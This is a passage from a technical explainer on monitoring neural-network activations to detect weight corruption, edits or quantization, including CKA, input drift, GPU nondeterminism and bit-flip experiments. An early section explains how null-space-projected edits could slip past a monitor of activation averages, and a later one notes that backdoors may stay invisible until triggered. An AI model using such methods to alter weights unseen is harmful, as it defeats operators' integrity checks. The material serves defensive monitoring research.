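With 600,000 weights, this shift is about 775 times smaller than the largest that a change of the same length could cause, but it is not zero. An accidental change shows up in the average only if the shift it causes exceeds the noise.

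The average m can hide a change because it is taken over many inputs. If raising a weight increases a unit's activation on some inputs and decreases it on others, the effects partly cancel in m, even though the activation on each of those inputs changes. The factor √q does not by itself put averages at a disadvantage, because the activation on any single input shrinks by the same factor.

This estimate does not apply to bit flips. A flip changes a single weight, so the change is not in a random direction, and flipping a high exponent bit changes the weight by far too much for the first-order formula to hold.

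Someone who knows M can choose δ to avoid the averages on purpose. *AlphaEdit* (2024) does something stricter for a benign reason: it rewrites particular facts in a language model while protecting the rest. Let the columns of K₀ be the activations that enter the edited layer for the protected facts. The method multiplies the weight update Δ by a projection P for which PK₀ = 0, so that

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0.$$

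The layer's output then stays the same for every protected fact, and so does any average of the output over those facts. In tests on three models, the distribution of hidden activations remained consistent with the original after 2,000 edits, whereas other editing methods shifted it markedly. A monitor of that distribution might well have failed to detect the edits.

The protection depends on the quality of K₀. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) notes that the method computes its protected directions once, from a fixed sample of knowledge. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured how much the edits disturbed existing knowledge in an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model. The disturbance grew as edits accumulated and often exceeded that of an older method with no projection. The paper attributes this to the null space (the set of directions with no effect on K₀) being only approximate. The two findings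 are compatible because individual activations can move while their overall distribution looks the same. They suggest that an attacker could use this trick against a monitor of averages, but would need a good sample of the monitored inputs and could not repeat it indefinitely.

### How many inputs an average needs

Let d be the shift in a statistic's mean, measured in standard deviations of that statistic across inputs. The average over n independent inputs has a standard error of 1/√n in the same units. A two-sided test at the 1% level raises an alarm when the average is more than 2.576 standard errors from the baseline. For 90% power, the true shift must exceed this threshold by another 1.282 standard errors. Therefore

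$$d\sqrt{n} = 2.576 + 1.282, \qquad n \approx \frac{14.9}{d^2}.$$

Detecting a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 1,500 inputs, and detecting a shift of a hundredth takes about 149,000. The formula assumes that the engineer knows the baseline mean exactly. If the engineer instead estimates it from a sample of the same size, both samples must be twice as large as the formula gives. More inputs are needed if they resemble their neighbours, as successive frames from one camera do.

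Monitoring 1,000 unit means instead of one only slightly more than doubles the number of samples required. To keep the same overall false-positive rate, the threshold for each mean rises to about 4.4 standard errors, which raises the requirement to 32.5/d² samples. Monitoring units separately also avoids the cancellation between them that can keep a layer's mean steady.

Rare changes are much harder to detect from the mean. Suppose a change affects one input in 10,000 and moves a unit's activation on that input by ten standard deviations. The mean shifts by only 0.001 standard deviations, so the test needs about 15 million inputs. A rule that flags any single activation above a threshold needs far fewer, because 23,000 inputs have about a 90% chance of including at least one affected input. If the activations follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 4.9 standard deviations keeps the chance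 of a false alarm over all 23,000 to about 1%, and the activation on an affected input will usually be far above it. Real activations often have heavier tails than a normal distribution, which would require a higher threshold.

The maximum is much worse than the mean at detecting a small shift in every activation. If every activation rises by 0.01 standard deviations, so does the maximum, but the maximum of 23,000 normal values varies by roughly 0.3 standard deviations from one batch to the next. The variance is between the mean and the maximum in its sensitivity to the rare change, which raises the variance by 1% and takes about 300,000 inputs to detect this way.

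An engineer can remove most of the noise in these calculations, which comes from differences between inputs, by running the same reference inputs before and after a change. If the old and new activations have a correlation of r, the differences between them have 2(1 − r) times the variance of the activations. With r = 0.999, detecting a shift of 0.01 takes about 300 reference inputs instead of 149,000 inputs from traffic. But if a change affects one input in 10,000, a set of 300 has only a 3% chance of including an affected input.

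### What each statistic discards

Every statistic is a way of throwing information away, and the changes it misses are the ones confined to what it throws away.

| Statistic | What it discards | A change that it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of a layer | Differences between units and between inputs | One unit's mean rises and another's falls |
| Mean of each unit | Spread around the mean | Activations of 1 and 1 become 0 and 2 |
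| Variance of each unit | The overall level | Every activation rises by the same amount |
| Share of zeros | The size of every non-zero activation | Every activation doubles |
| Maximum | All values except the largest | Only the smaller activations change |
| Skewness and kurtosis | Level and scale | Every activation doubles |
| Correlations between units | Each unit's own level and scale | One unit's activations double |
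| Full distribution of activation patterns | Which input produced which pattern | The two exchanged answers |

Correlations between units matter because the next layer combines their outputs. Suppose two units both output 1 on one input and 0 on another, so a readout that adds them gives 2 and 0. After a weight change, the units output 1 and 0 on the first input and 0 and 1 on the second, so the readout gives 1 both times. Each unit's own distribution is unchanged, but their correlation has gone from +1 to −1. The drawback of monitoring correlations is that a layer of 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs, and each pair's estimated correlation has its own sampling noise.

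Higher moments give more weight to extreme values, which makes them attractive for detecting rare changes, but the sample-size formula fails for them. By the formula's estimate, the average fourth power of the activations would reveal the one-in-10,000 change in about 1,300 inputs, but a sample of that size has only a 12% chance of containing even one affected input.

### Comparing whole layers with CKA

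Researchers who want one number for the similarity of two layers often use centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed for comparing networks of different designs and widths. Let X contain one layer's activations on a set of inputs, with a row for each input, a column for each unit, and the mean of each column subtracted. Let Y contain the other layer's activations on the same inputs. The matrix XXᵀ lists the dot product of every pair of inputs in the first layer, and YYᵀ does the same for the second. Linear CKA measures how well these two lists agree:

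$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}.$$

The double bars with F denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 if one layer's activations are a rotated and uniformly scaled copy of the other's.

This invariance is useful for comparing separately trained networks, whose units don't correspond. It is a weakness in a monitor, because a rotation that the next layer does not undo changes the network's answers but not the CKA. The exchanged-answers network has a CKA of exactly 1 with its original. With only two inputs, CKA depends only on whether their activation patterns differ, so it would be 1 after almost any change.

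CKA is also insensitive to most of a layer's directions. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, one at a time. Principal components are independent directions in the activations, ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and the deletions began with the smallest. The researchers counted a difference as detectable once it exceeded the usual difference between two networks trained from different random starting points. CKA did not reach this threshold until 97% of the components were gone. By then, the accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a sentence's sentiment from the activations, had fallen from 80% to 63%, with 50% being chance. Orthogonal Procrustes distance, which measures the mismatch left after the best possible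 rotation, reached the threshold with about 85% of the components deleted, when accuracy was 70%. A third measure, PWCCA, reached it at about 55%, when accuracy was 75%, but it also reported large differences between networks that differed only in their random start.

The cause lies in the formula. If σᵢ² is proportional to the variance along component i, deleting some components leaves

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\sigma_i^4}{\sum_{\text{all}}\sigma_i^4}}.$$

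If a layer has one component with σ = 10 and 99 components with σ = 1, deleting all 99 small components removes half of the total variance but lowers CKA only to 0.995.

Later work found the same pattern. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeated the test on an image classifier and got an average threshold of 99% for CKA and about 90% for its own measure. In *Geometric Stability* (2026), CKA was still 0.972 for image representations and 0.993 for language representations when only 300 components remained. That paper's own measure, which is based on how well two groups of a layer's features agree, fell from 0.73 to −0.14 for images and from 0.76 to −0.10 for language. Part of this fall may come from rewriting the activations in new coordinates, which by itself loses no information.

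The 97% figure probably overstates the problem for a deployed model. Two separately trained networks differ a great deal, whereas a monitor compares a model with its own earlier activations on the same inputs. If reruns of the unchanged model give a CKA of 0.99999, a value of 0.995 clearly indicates a change. CKA still weights directions unevenly, so a change in the small components has to be much larger than one in the large components to affect it equally.

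CKA can also drop sharply when behaviour barely changes. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that moving some of the inputs' activations far enough in one direction drives linear CKA down to a limit that is usually small. Moving a single input's activations is enough in theory. In their experiment with 10,000 images, moving one point brought CKA close to zero, but the point had to move a long way. Moving a whole class of images had the same effect over a much shorter distance, even in a direction that left the classes as easy to separate as before. They also retrained an image classifier so that the CKA values between its layers formed patterns they chose, including pictures of a Christmas tree and a carrot. For the pictures, accuracy fell only from 85.9% to between 85.3% and 85.7%.

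CKA's sensitivity to outliers is partly an advantage for a monitor. A memory fault that produces enormous activations on a few inputs should lower CKA even if the other inputs are unaffected. But an engineer can't judge from the CKA value alone whether a drop matters. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, notes that little research relates such scores to what networks do. In the harder tests by Ding and colleagues, none of the measures was a good predictor of differences in networks' accuracy on unusual inputs.

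One response is to score each input separately. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, compare an input's row of dot products in one network with its row in the other. They trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random initialization. Such pairs typically have a CKA above 0.9, yet on average about 710 of the 10,000 test images scored below 0.85, and the two networks disagreed most about these images. The score still depends only on how inputs lie relative to one another, so it too equals 1 for both inputs in the exchanged-answers network. More simply, an operator who has stored a deployed model's earlier activations can subtract them from the new ones, input by input and unit by unit, because both sets come from the same units.

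Another response addresses sampling error. The usual estimate of CKA from a limited set of inputs tends to be too high, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes, and Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They study the distance between the two lists of dot products instead of their normalised agreement. Its square does have an unbiased estimator, whose variance is at most a constant times

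$$\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1}{M} + \frac{1}{N_X} + \frac{1}{N_Y},$$

where M is here the number of inputs, and N_X and N_Y are the numbers of units sampled from the two layers. The rate does not depend on how complex the inputs are, and the estimate becomes more precise as the two layers become more alike. Unlike CKA, the distance also changes when all activations double. It is still unaffected by rotations, and large components still dominate it because it compares squared variances. Xiong and colleagues do not claim that it is the better measure in general. They also warn that bootstrapping, the standard way to estimate its uncertainty from the data, becomes unreliable when the true distance is at or near zero. An unchanged model is exactly that case, so a monitor would need a different method, such as a permutation test, to set its threshold.

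## Telling a changed model from changed inputs

An activation depends on both the weights and the input, so its distribution over live traffic can shift when either changes. The mix of inputs changes all the time and can move an activation's average further than a weight fault does.

### A new mix of users

The two-unit network from earlier has hidden weights [[1, 0], [0, 3]] and readout weights [2, 1]. Suppose half of its traffic comes from users who always send the input (1, 0), and the other half from users who always send (0, 1). Unit 2 responds only to the second group, with an activation of 3, so its mean activation is 1.5.

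If the second group's share falls to 40%, the mean drops to 1.2, but every user still gets the right answer. If a fault instead lowers the weight from 3 to 2.8, the mean drops only to 1.4, but the second group now gets 2.8 instead of 3. An alarm that goes off when the mean is below 1.3 would detect the harmless change and miss the fault.

The two effects can also cancel. If the weight rises to 3.75 while the second group's share falls to 40%, the mean stays at 1.5, but the second group's answer is 25% too high.

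In general, let a(x; θ) be a unit's activation, and let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of inputs before and after. The shift in the mean is

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[a(x;\theta_1)]-\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[a(x;\theta_0)] = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[a(x;\theta_0)]-\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[a(x;\theta_0)]\Big) + \mathbb{E}_{P_1}\big[a(x;\theta_1)-a(x;\theta_0)\big].$$

The large bracket is the effect of switching to the new inputs while keeping the old weights, and the last term is the effect of then switching to the new weights. A monitor of live traffic measures only the sum of these effects. In the cancelling case they are −0.3 and +0.3, so the sum is zero.

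Extra statistics can sometimes distinguish a changed model from changed inputs. In this network, unit 2's share of zeros depends only on the mix of users, and the mean of its non-zero activations depends only on the weight, so an engineer who logged both could identify each change. But this works only because everyone in a group sends the same input. Sateesan and Dushku's monitor records the mean and standard deviation of each input, which would reveal a dimmer camera but not a switch from photographs of animals to photographs of plants with the same brightness and contrast.

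### Monitors built to detect input shift

Many activation monitors address the opposite problem of detecting changes in the inputs while the weights stay fixed. One approach adapts the control chart, which factories use to detect when a process leaves its normal range. The monitor ranks each new list of activations by how central it would be among the lists from the training data, and raises an alarm when the ranks become unusually low.

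Other monitors compare averages. Ackerman, Dube and Farchi (2020), in *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers*, averaged the activations just before the output over batches of 16 images and measured how far each average was from the training average. After 59 batches of one kind of image, such as animals, they introduced another kind, such as plants. In their simulations, repeating a test at the 5% level after every new observation raised at least one false alarm in about 23% of runs of 100 observations, even though the data had not changed. They therefore used a sequential test, whose threshold allows for the earlier checks. It detected the new images in all 15 pairings without a false alarm. A simpler test on a sliding window also detected all 15, sooner on average but with more false alarms. These trials had only 59 unchanged batches each, which is short for testing a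 monitor that must run for months.

In *MAGDiff*, Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024) multiply the weight of each connection into a layer by the incoming activation, which gives a table of products for every image. They average these tables over the training images of each class, then measure the distance from a new image's table to each class average. They compare the distances for new images with those for clean ones using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. When they added moderate noise to half of a set of handwritten digits, the test had a power of 93.3% with 100 images, compared with 17.6% for the same test on the network's output probabilities.

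The products contain the weights, so this method should also respond to a changed weight if the activation it multiplies is not zero. It would miss a rescaling of the units that feed the layer, which leaves these products unchanged. Arnal and colleagues kept the weights fixed, so they did not measure how well the method detects a fault.

Ayers, Ramanan and Khan (2025), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Neural Networks Using Chi-squared Goodness of Fit Testing*, compare the whole distribution of each unit's activations on new images with its distribution on baseline images. They sort the activations from 500 new images into 30 bins and compare the counts with those from 500 baseline images. They repeat the test for 20 groups of images, and a unit passes if more than half of its tests find no difference at the 1% level. When they inverted the brightness of handwritten digits, the accuracy of their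 simplest network fell from 90.7% to 5.4%, and the share of units that passed fell from 60.3% to 0.2%.

About 40% of the units failed on ordinary test images, probably because the test's formula treats the baseline counts as exact, although they also come from a random sample. If all 30 bins are well filled, sampling noise alone gives the statistic an expected value of about 58, above the threshold of 49.6. An operator using this method would have to measure the normal failure rate instead of relying on the nominal 1%.

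In all these experiments, the researchers knew that the weights had not changed, so they could attribute every true alarm to the inputs. The operator of a deployed model may not know this, and so cannot tell from the same alarm whether the inputs or the weights have changed. Unfamiliar inputs can also set off a monitor built to detect damaged weights, which is why Sateesan and Dushku tested theirs on such inputs as well.

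### Drift without a change in connections

Many neuroscientists have attributed representational drift to changes in synapses. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (Haimerl and Machens, 2025) shows in simulations that changes in excitability (how readily a cell fires) can produce the same drift.

In their model, neuron n has a list of weights Dₙ and a threshold Tₙ. It fires when

$$D_n^{\top}(x-y) \ge T_n,$$

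where x is the incoming signal and y is the estimate of x that a fixed readout computes from the network's spikes. Each spike moves the estimate by Dₙ, which reduces the error and makes neurons with similar weights less likely to fire. The weights therefore determine which errors a neuron corrects, and the threshold determines how large an error it tolerates.

Haimerl and Machens first simulated six neurons that tracked a signal with two components. When they raised one neuron's threshold, it fired less and inhibited its neighbours less. The neighbours then took over some of the signals it used to respond to, so the directions that drew their strongest responses moved towards its own. No weight had changed, and the readout still tracked the signal, with slightly larger errors in one direction.

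They then simulated 2,592 neurons that encoded small images, with thresholds that varied randomly from day to day. Cells dropped out of the code and came back, their preferred line angles shifted, and the activity patterns for the same image became less similar over time. A decoder fitted on the first day became less accurate on later days. These changes were about as large as those in several animal recordings, yet the error of the network's own readout stayed constant. Drift in recorded activity is therefore weak evidence that synapses have changed, even if a fixed decoder fails.

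The size of the shifts in a cell's preferred direction might help to distinguish changes in excitability from changes in weights. When only excitability varies, the shifts stay limited because the cell's preference remains tied to its weights. In a separate simulation with drifting weights, cells could eventually come to prefer any direction. But their shifts also clustered around zero at first, so a short recording might not be enough to tell the two causes apart.

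An unmeasured input can also act like a change in excitability. Haimerl and Machens cite recordings from flying bats in which changes in the flight path fully accounted for the apparent drift. A deployed language model can have unmeasured inputs too, such as the instruction to be brief that Anthropic added to its coding assistant. But it has no excitability that varies independently of its stored parameters. The closest equivalent is a unit's bias, a constant stored with the weights and added to the weighted sum of the unit's inputs.

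### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Reference inputs make P₁ equal to P₀, so the large bracket in the equation above vanishes. The operator can also skip the averaging and compute the difference for each reference input xᵢ:

$$d_i = a(x_i;\theta_1)-a(x_i;\theta_0).$$

In the two-unit network, the fault changes unit 2's activation on (0, 1) from 3 to 2.8, whatever the users are sending that day.

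For a language model, the operator should fix the text of the answer as well as the prompt. If the model generates its own answer and one token differs, the activations at every later token are computed from different input.

An operator needs only modest storage to keep reference activations. *TOPLOC* (2025), which describes a method for checking a provider's computations, calculates that the final hidden activations of Llama 3.1 8B take up 8,192 bytes per token. At that rate, storing one layer's activations for 300 reference texts of 100 tokens each takes about 246 megabytes.

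An outside verifier would want to transmit much less. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, compress a list of D activations by multiplying it by a random matrix P with only k rows:

$$f = Pa.$$

The provider and the verifier project activations with the same random matrix, then measure the distance ‖f − f̂‖ between the provider's projection f and the projection f̂ from a trusted copy of the model. Random projections approximately preserve relative distances, so a large difference in the activations usually remains large after projection. This method detected four-bit quantization of the weights with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens of text. A version that compared only the tokens the models chose needed up to 300 tokens, because two slightly different models usually choose the same token.

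### Why the same weights give different numbers

A non-zero dᵢ can occur without any change, because computers round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit format that many language models use. The smallest number above 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 to that gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result.

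Yuan and colleagues attribute the varying order to the scheduling of parallel threads on the graphics processor (GPU). Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from an AI company, disputes this explanation. Its author, Horace He, repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results. But the result for one row changed when he processed that row on its own instead of in a batch of 2,048. GPU programs divide long sums among processor cores differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of addition. On a busy server, the batch size depends on how many requests other people are sending, which no single user can see or control.

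*LLM-42* (2026) also traces the variation to rounding combined with changing batches, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats batch size as its source when a model runs on a single GPU. In models that send each token to a few specialised subnetworks, called experts, the other requests in a batch can also affect which experts a token reaches.

Numerical differences between runs of the same model on the same input are usually tiny, but they can change the text. Horace He asked a language model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

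Hardware adds to the variation. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For a reasoning model with seven billion weights, accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. In one example, the token "know" had a probability of 49.75% in one run and 46.64% in another, where "have" was slightly more likely at 46.65%. A monitor that doesn't account for this noise could wrongly flag a three-point shift as a weight change.

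An operator can remove much of the noise, but doing so slows the model down. Horace He rewrote the GPU programs so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. With such programs, and with the hardware and software held fixed, the operator can again check for exact equality. Running the reference inputs in FP32 would also reduce the noise, but it would not test the arithmetic used to serve users.

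When an unchanged model's outputs vary between runs, the operator has to measure that variation and set a threshold above it. Karvonen and colleagues ran unchanged models on two types of GPU and in several configurations, and pooled the results to define normal variation. Permitting a wider range of configurations makes small changes harder to detect. For Llama 3.1 8B, about four tokens were enough to detect that the model was storing its intermediate results for earlier tokens in eight-bit numbers. For a noisier model with 30 billion weights, detecting the same change took as many as 16 to 20 tokens. Switching that model to another software library changed the chosen tokens about as much as eight-bit storage did, so Karvonen and colleagues left the library out of the normal range. The user has to decide whether such a difference counts as a fault, because that can't be determined statistically.

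### Inputs that the reference set does not resemble

Reference inputs can't reveal a change in weights they don't use. A language model, for example, stores a separate vector of weights for each token in its vocabulary and looks up only the vectors for the tokens in its input. If the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, a reference text of 30,000 tokens leaves at least 98,000 vectors unused. A fault in one of those would not change any hidden activation on the reference set, although it might change a logit in models that also use the vectors to compute their output. Someone who tests only in English could therefore miss a fault that garbles Korean. In a mixture-of-experts model, they could also miss a fault in any expert that no reference input is routed to.

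If the statistics of live traffic shift but the activations on the reference inputs do not, the most likely explanation is a change in the inputs. However, a weight change that affects only unfamiliar inputs would look the same.

An operator with a trusted copy of the model can reduce this gap by running a sample of live traffic through that copy, as in Karvonen and colleagues' method. The copy processes the finished text in a single pass, often at three to five times as many tokens per second as when generating text. The comparison covers what users are sending now, though a small sample will still miss rare inputs.

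## Experiments with activation monitors on corrupted weights

Cameras and satellites rarely have room to store a trusted copy of their model, so a monitor on such a device has to compare activations with information collected from the undamaged model before deployment. To test these monitors, researchers flip bits in the stored weights and count the alarms.

### Large activations as a symptom

Flipping a high exponent bit usually makes a weight enormous, which tends to make some later activations enormous too. In *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023) built a monitor based on this effect for three object detectors and two image classifiers. They observed that a memory fault typically raises a few activations greatly, whereas a noisy or blurred image shifts many activations slightly.

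For every image, the monitor adds up the activations in each channel of a convolutional layer. (A channel is a group of units that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image.) It then records eleven quantiles of these sums: the minimum, the maximum and the nine values that divide the sums into tenths. A decision tree trained on labelled examples of faults compares the quantiles with their ranges on fault-free images and decides whether to raise an alarm.

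For an object detector with 75 convolutional layers, the full monitor used 825 quantiles, but using only two or three of them preserved at least 95% of its performance. One of the monitored layers almost always had to be near the end of the network, because a fault doesn't change the activations of earlier layers.

The monitor caught about 98% of the faults, and about 96% of its alarms were correct. Both figures count only faults that changed the network's prediction, and they combine flips in weights with flips in temporarily stored activations. Random flips changed the prediction in only about 1–3% of cases, so Geissler and colleagues added many runs with flips in the three highest exponent bits. The 98% detection rate therefore mostly reflects the faults that are easiest to detect.

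The tree also distinguished memory faults from noise, blur and low contrast in the images, with precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of faults caught) both above 94%. This would help an operator tell whether the model or its inputs have changed. But its training data included only these three kinds of image fault, so the tree might well misclassify a fourth kind as a memory fault.

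### Random flips in a small image classifier

Sateesan and Dushku trained their monitor without examples of faults. It learns the normal range of its eight numbers for each predicted class from 50,000 images. If the network classifies an image as a ship, the monitor checks whether the eight numbers are typical of images that the undamaged network classified as ships. The network has three convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and about 600,000 weights. It correctly classifies 84.0% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With the weights intact, the monitor flagged 1.03% of 8,000 test images.

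Sateesan and Dushku then flipped randomly chosen bits in the 32-bit weights. In each of three runs, they accumulated flips from 1 to 500 and measured accuracy and the share of flagged inferences at six points.

| Flips | First trajectory: points lost, share flagged | Second trajectory | Third trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0, 1.0% | 0.0, 1.0% | 0.0, 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.0, 1.0% | 72.7, 100% | 0.0, 1.0% |
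| 50 | 49.6, 66.6% | 72.7, 100% | −0.1, 1.0% |
| 100 | 49.6, 66.5% | 72.7, 100% | 0.0, 1.0% |
| 200 | 49.6, 66.6% | 73.3, 100% | 0.0, 1.1% |
| 500 | 61.8, 81.4% | 73.3, 100% | 73.7, 100% |

Eight of the 18 models lost at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, and the monitor flagged 1.0% to 1.1% of their inferences, nearly the same share as for the intact network. The other ten lost 49.6 to 73.7 points, and the monitor flagged 66.5% to 100% of their inferences, averaging 88.1%.

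The number of flips predicts the damage poorly. Ten flips ruined the network on the second trajectory, while 200 made no difference on the third. Of 200 random flips in 32-bit weights, about six should hit the highest exponent bit, so the third network probably contained several enormous weights. The ReLU probably prevented them from doing harm. An enormous negative weight pushes a unit's sum below zero whenever the incoming activation is positive, and the ReLU then sets the unit's output to zero. Losing one unit usually has little effect on the network.

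In the first trajectory, the monitor probably flagged nearly every inference that the fault had ruined and few others. Suppose a fault ruins a share q of the inferences, so that accuracy on those images falls from 84% to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Overall accuracy then falls by 74q points. If q equals the flagged shares of 67% and 81%, the losses are about 50 and 60 points, close to the measured 49.6 and 61.8. The remaining third of the images may have produced a zero at the input of the damaged weight, so the damage had no effect on them.

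The 18 models provide less evidence than their number suggests. The three that lost 49.6 points probably did so because of the same flip. No model lost between 0.1 and 49.6 points, so the experiment does not show what happens when a fault causes a loss of, say, five points. If such a fault corrupted 7% of inferences and did not affect the rest, the two-of-three rule would still raise an alarm in about one window in 60. If it only made the model misclassify borderline images, all eight numbers could stay within their ranges.

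Sateesan and Dushku repeated the test with weights in FP8, an 8-bit format that also has an exponent. Thirteen of the 18 models stayed within 0.2 points of their original accuracy, and the monitor flagged about 1% of their inferences. The other five lost 73.8 points, and the monitor flagged every inference. In all five, a bit flip turned a weight into "not a number", a value that spreads through any later sum. A simple check for invalid values would probably have caught these errors, and Geissler and colleagues excluded such cases from their scores for that reason.

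On the first FP8 trajectory, the network was useless after 100 flips, normal after 200 and useless again after 500. If the flips accumulated, the network could have recovered only if a later flip hit the weight that caused the damage, which has a chance of about one in 6,000. The FP8 flips may therefore not have accumulated as described.

With 8-bit and 4-bit integer weights, even 500 random bit flips barely reduced accuracy, so there was little harm to detect. These formats have no exponent, which limits how much one flip can change a weight.

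### The choice of statistics and alarm rule

Separate ranges for each class detected weight faults no better than a single set of ranges for all classes. Both flagged an average of 88.1% of the harmful models' inferences. A more elaborate detector, which measures how far all eight numbers together lie from their class average and allows for correlations between them, flagged 66.4% of one badly damaged model's inferences, compared with 66.5% for simple ranges.

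Using more numbers could make detection much worse. When the elaborate detector used the average activations of the 128 channels in the last convolutional layer instead of the eight numbers, it flagged only 1.3% of the damaged model's inferences. Sateesan and Dushku think that many barely affected numbers diluted a few informative ones. Another possible explanation is that the fault was in one of the fully connected layers, where it could not have affected the convolutional layers.

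The alarm rule matters as much as the statistics. If flags are independent, the two-of-three rule has at least a 99% chance of detecting even the least conspicuous harmful model within twelve inferences. But it would also give a false alarm every five to ten minutes on a camera that processes ten images a second. Sateesan and Dushku calculate that requiring four flags in six inferences reduces this to one false alarm in 9.2 million inferences, or about one every eleven days for the same camera. The chance of detection within twelve inferences falls only to 93.6%.

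### Unfamiliar and manipulated images

The monitor was much weaker at detecting unusual inputs. It flagged 13.6% of photographs of house numbers, which the network had never learned to classify. Among 15 kinds of image degradation at their highest severity, it flagged 76.2% of images with reduced contrast, 15.3% of those with fog and at most 5.7% of any other kind. Low contrast was flagged most often because it mainly affects one of the eight numbers, the standard deviation of the input.

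Sateesan and Dushku also altered images slightly to make the network misclassify them. The monitor flagged 16.1% of the successful alterations made with one method and 1.3% of those made with another. The class-specific ranges did help here. A single set of ranges for all classes flagged only 4.1% of the first kind. An altered image can produce values that are normal overall but unusual for the class the network now predicts.

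The results on house numbers also show that AUC can be misleading. The entropy of the network's output separated house numbers from ordinary images with an AUC of 0.836, but it detected only 2.8% of the house numbers at a 1% false-positive rate.

A persistent change in the inputs can cause an alarm even if the monitor flags few individual images. If 13.6% of inferences were flagged independently, about 5% of three-inference windows would trigger an alarm, compared with 0.03% for ordinary images. The monitor would therefore soon raise an alarm if a camera's images suddenly changed to only house numbers.

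### Detection in proportion to damage

Sateesan and Dushku call their monitor's response to weight faults "impact-proportional", meaning that it flags a corrupted model about as often as the corruption affects the model's behaviour. This is useful for reliability because restoring a model on a satellite is expensive, and halting the system after every flipped bit could do more harm than the flips. Of the 36 corrupted models, 21 worked about as well as before, so reloading them would have helped users little.

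The same property is a weakness when the goal is to verify integrity, meaning that the weights are still the ones someone tested. The monitor could not distinguish those 21 models from intact ones, whereas a checksum of the weights also catches harmless flips, which can be an early sign of failing memory. On the third trajectory, the monitor gave no warning after 200 flips, and by 500 the network was useless.

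"Harmless" here also means harmless on the test images. The monitor could detect a backdoor only from the inferences that trigger it, as with a single manipulated image. Sateesan and Dushku tested only random flips and left attacker-chosen flips to future work.

### A classifier trained on damaged models

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) detects damage from nine statistics of each layer's activations over a batch of inputs. Seven are the mean, variance, share of near-zero values, entropy, sum of squares, skewness and kurtosis. The other two measure how far the activations have turned away from a stored profile of the clean model and how much their frequency spectrum has shifted. Three classifiers, trained on labelled statistics from clean and attacked models, vote on whether a new case is damaged.

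Rahaman and colleagues condense this vote into a tiny neural network that would fit on a chip. They estimate that this network and the circuits that collect its statistics would add under 3% to energy use and about 10% to the time per inference, but their detection figures come from the three full classifiers, which they ran in software.

They report "detection accuracy", which normally means the share of all verdicts, including those on clean models, that are correct. It was 95–98% for flips in the exponent, 90–93% for flips in the sign bit and 70–75% for flips in the mantissa (the fraction). For mantissa flips they also report 10–15% false positives and 15–20% false negatives, which fit the stated accuracy only if they are shares of all verdicts. If half of the cases were clean, the detector would then have flagged 20–30% of the clean cases and missed 30–40% of the changed ones.

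For a single flip at a random position, detection accuracy was 91.3%, with 4.2% false alarms. With eight flips, accuracy rose to 97.4%, with 2.9% false alarms. Accuracy here includes clean models correctly passed as well as changed models caught. If the single-flip test had equal numbers of clean and changed cases, and the detector raised false alarms on 4.2% of the clean ones, it caught about 87% of the changed ones.

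The 91.3% figure for single flips is also hard to reconcile with the results for separate groups of bits. The 32-bit format has 23 mantissa bits, eight exponent bits and one sign bit. Weighting the three accuracies by these counts gives about 79%, and no more than 81%, for a flip at a random position. The two tests may have used different models or differed in some other way, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution about the single-flip figure.

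The most useful statistic varied from test to test. Single bit flips strongly affected entropy and the frequency spectrum but had little effect on the mean or the share of near-zero activations, so an engineer who logged only average activations would probably have missed one. In a separate comparison of a clean and an attacked network, however, the share of near-zero activations fell clearly, while entropy barely changed.

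Detection was less reliable for language models, with accuracies from 74% to 95%. The lowest was for BERT-Large, after 200 flips had cut its question-answering accuracy from 91% to 1.25%. Testing the damaged model on a few questions with known answers would have detected the change more reliably.

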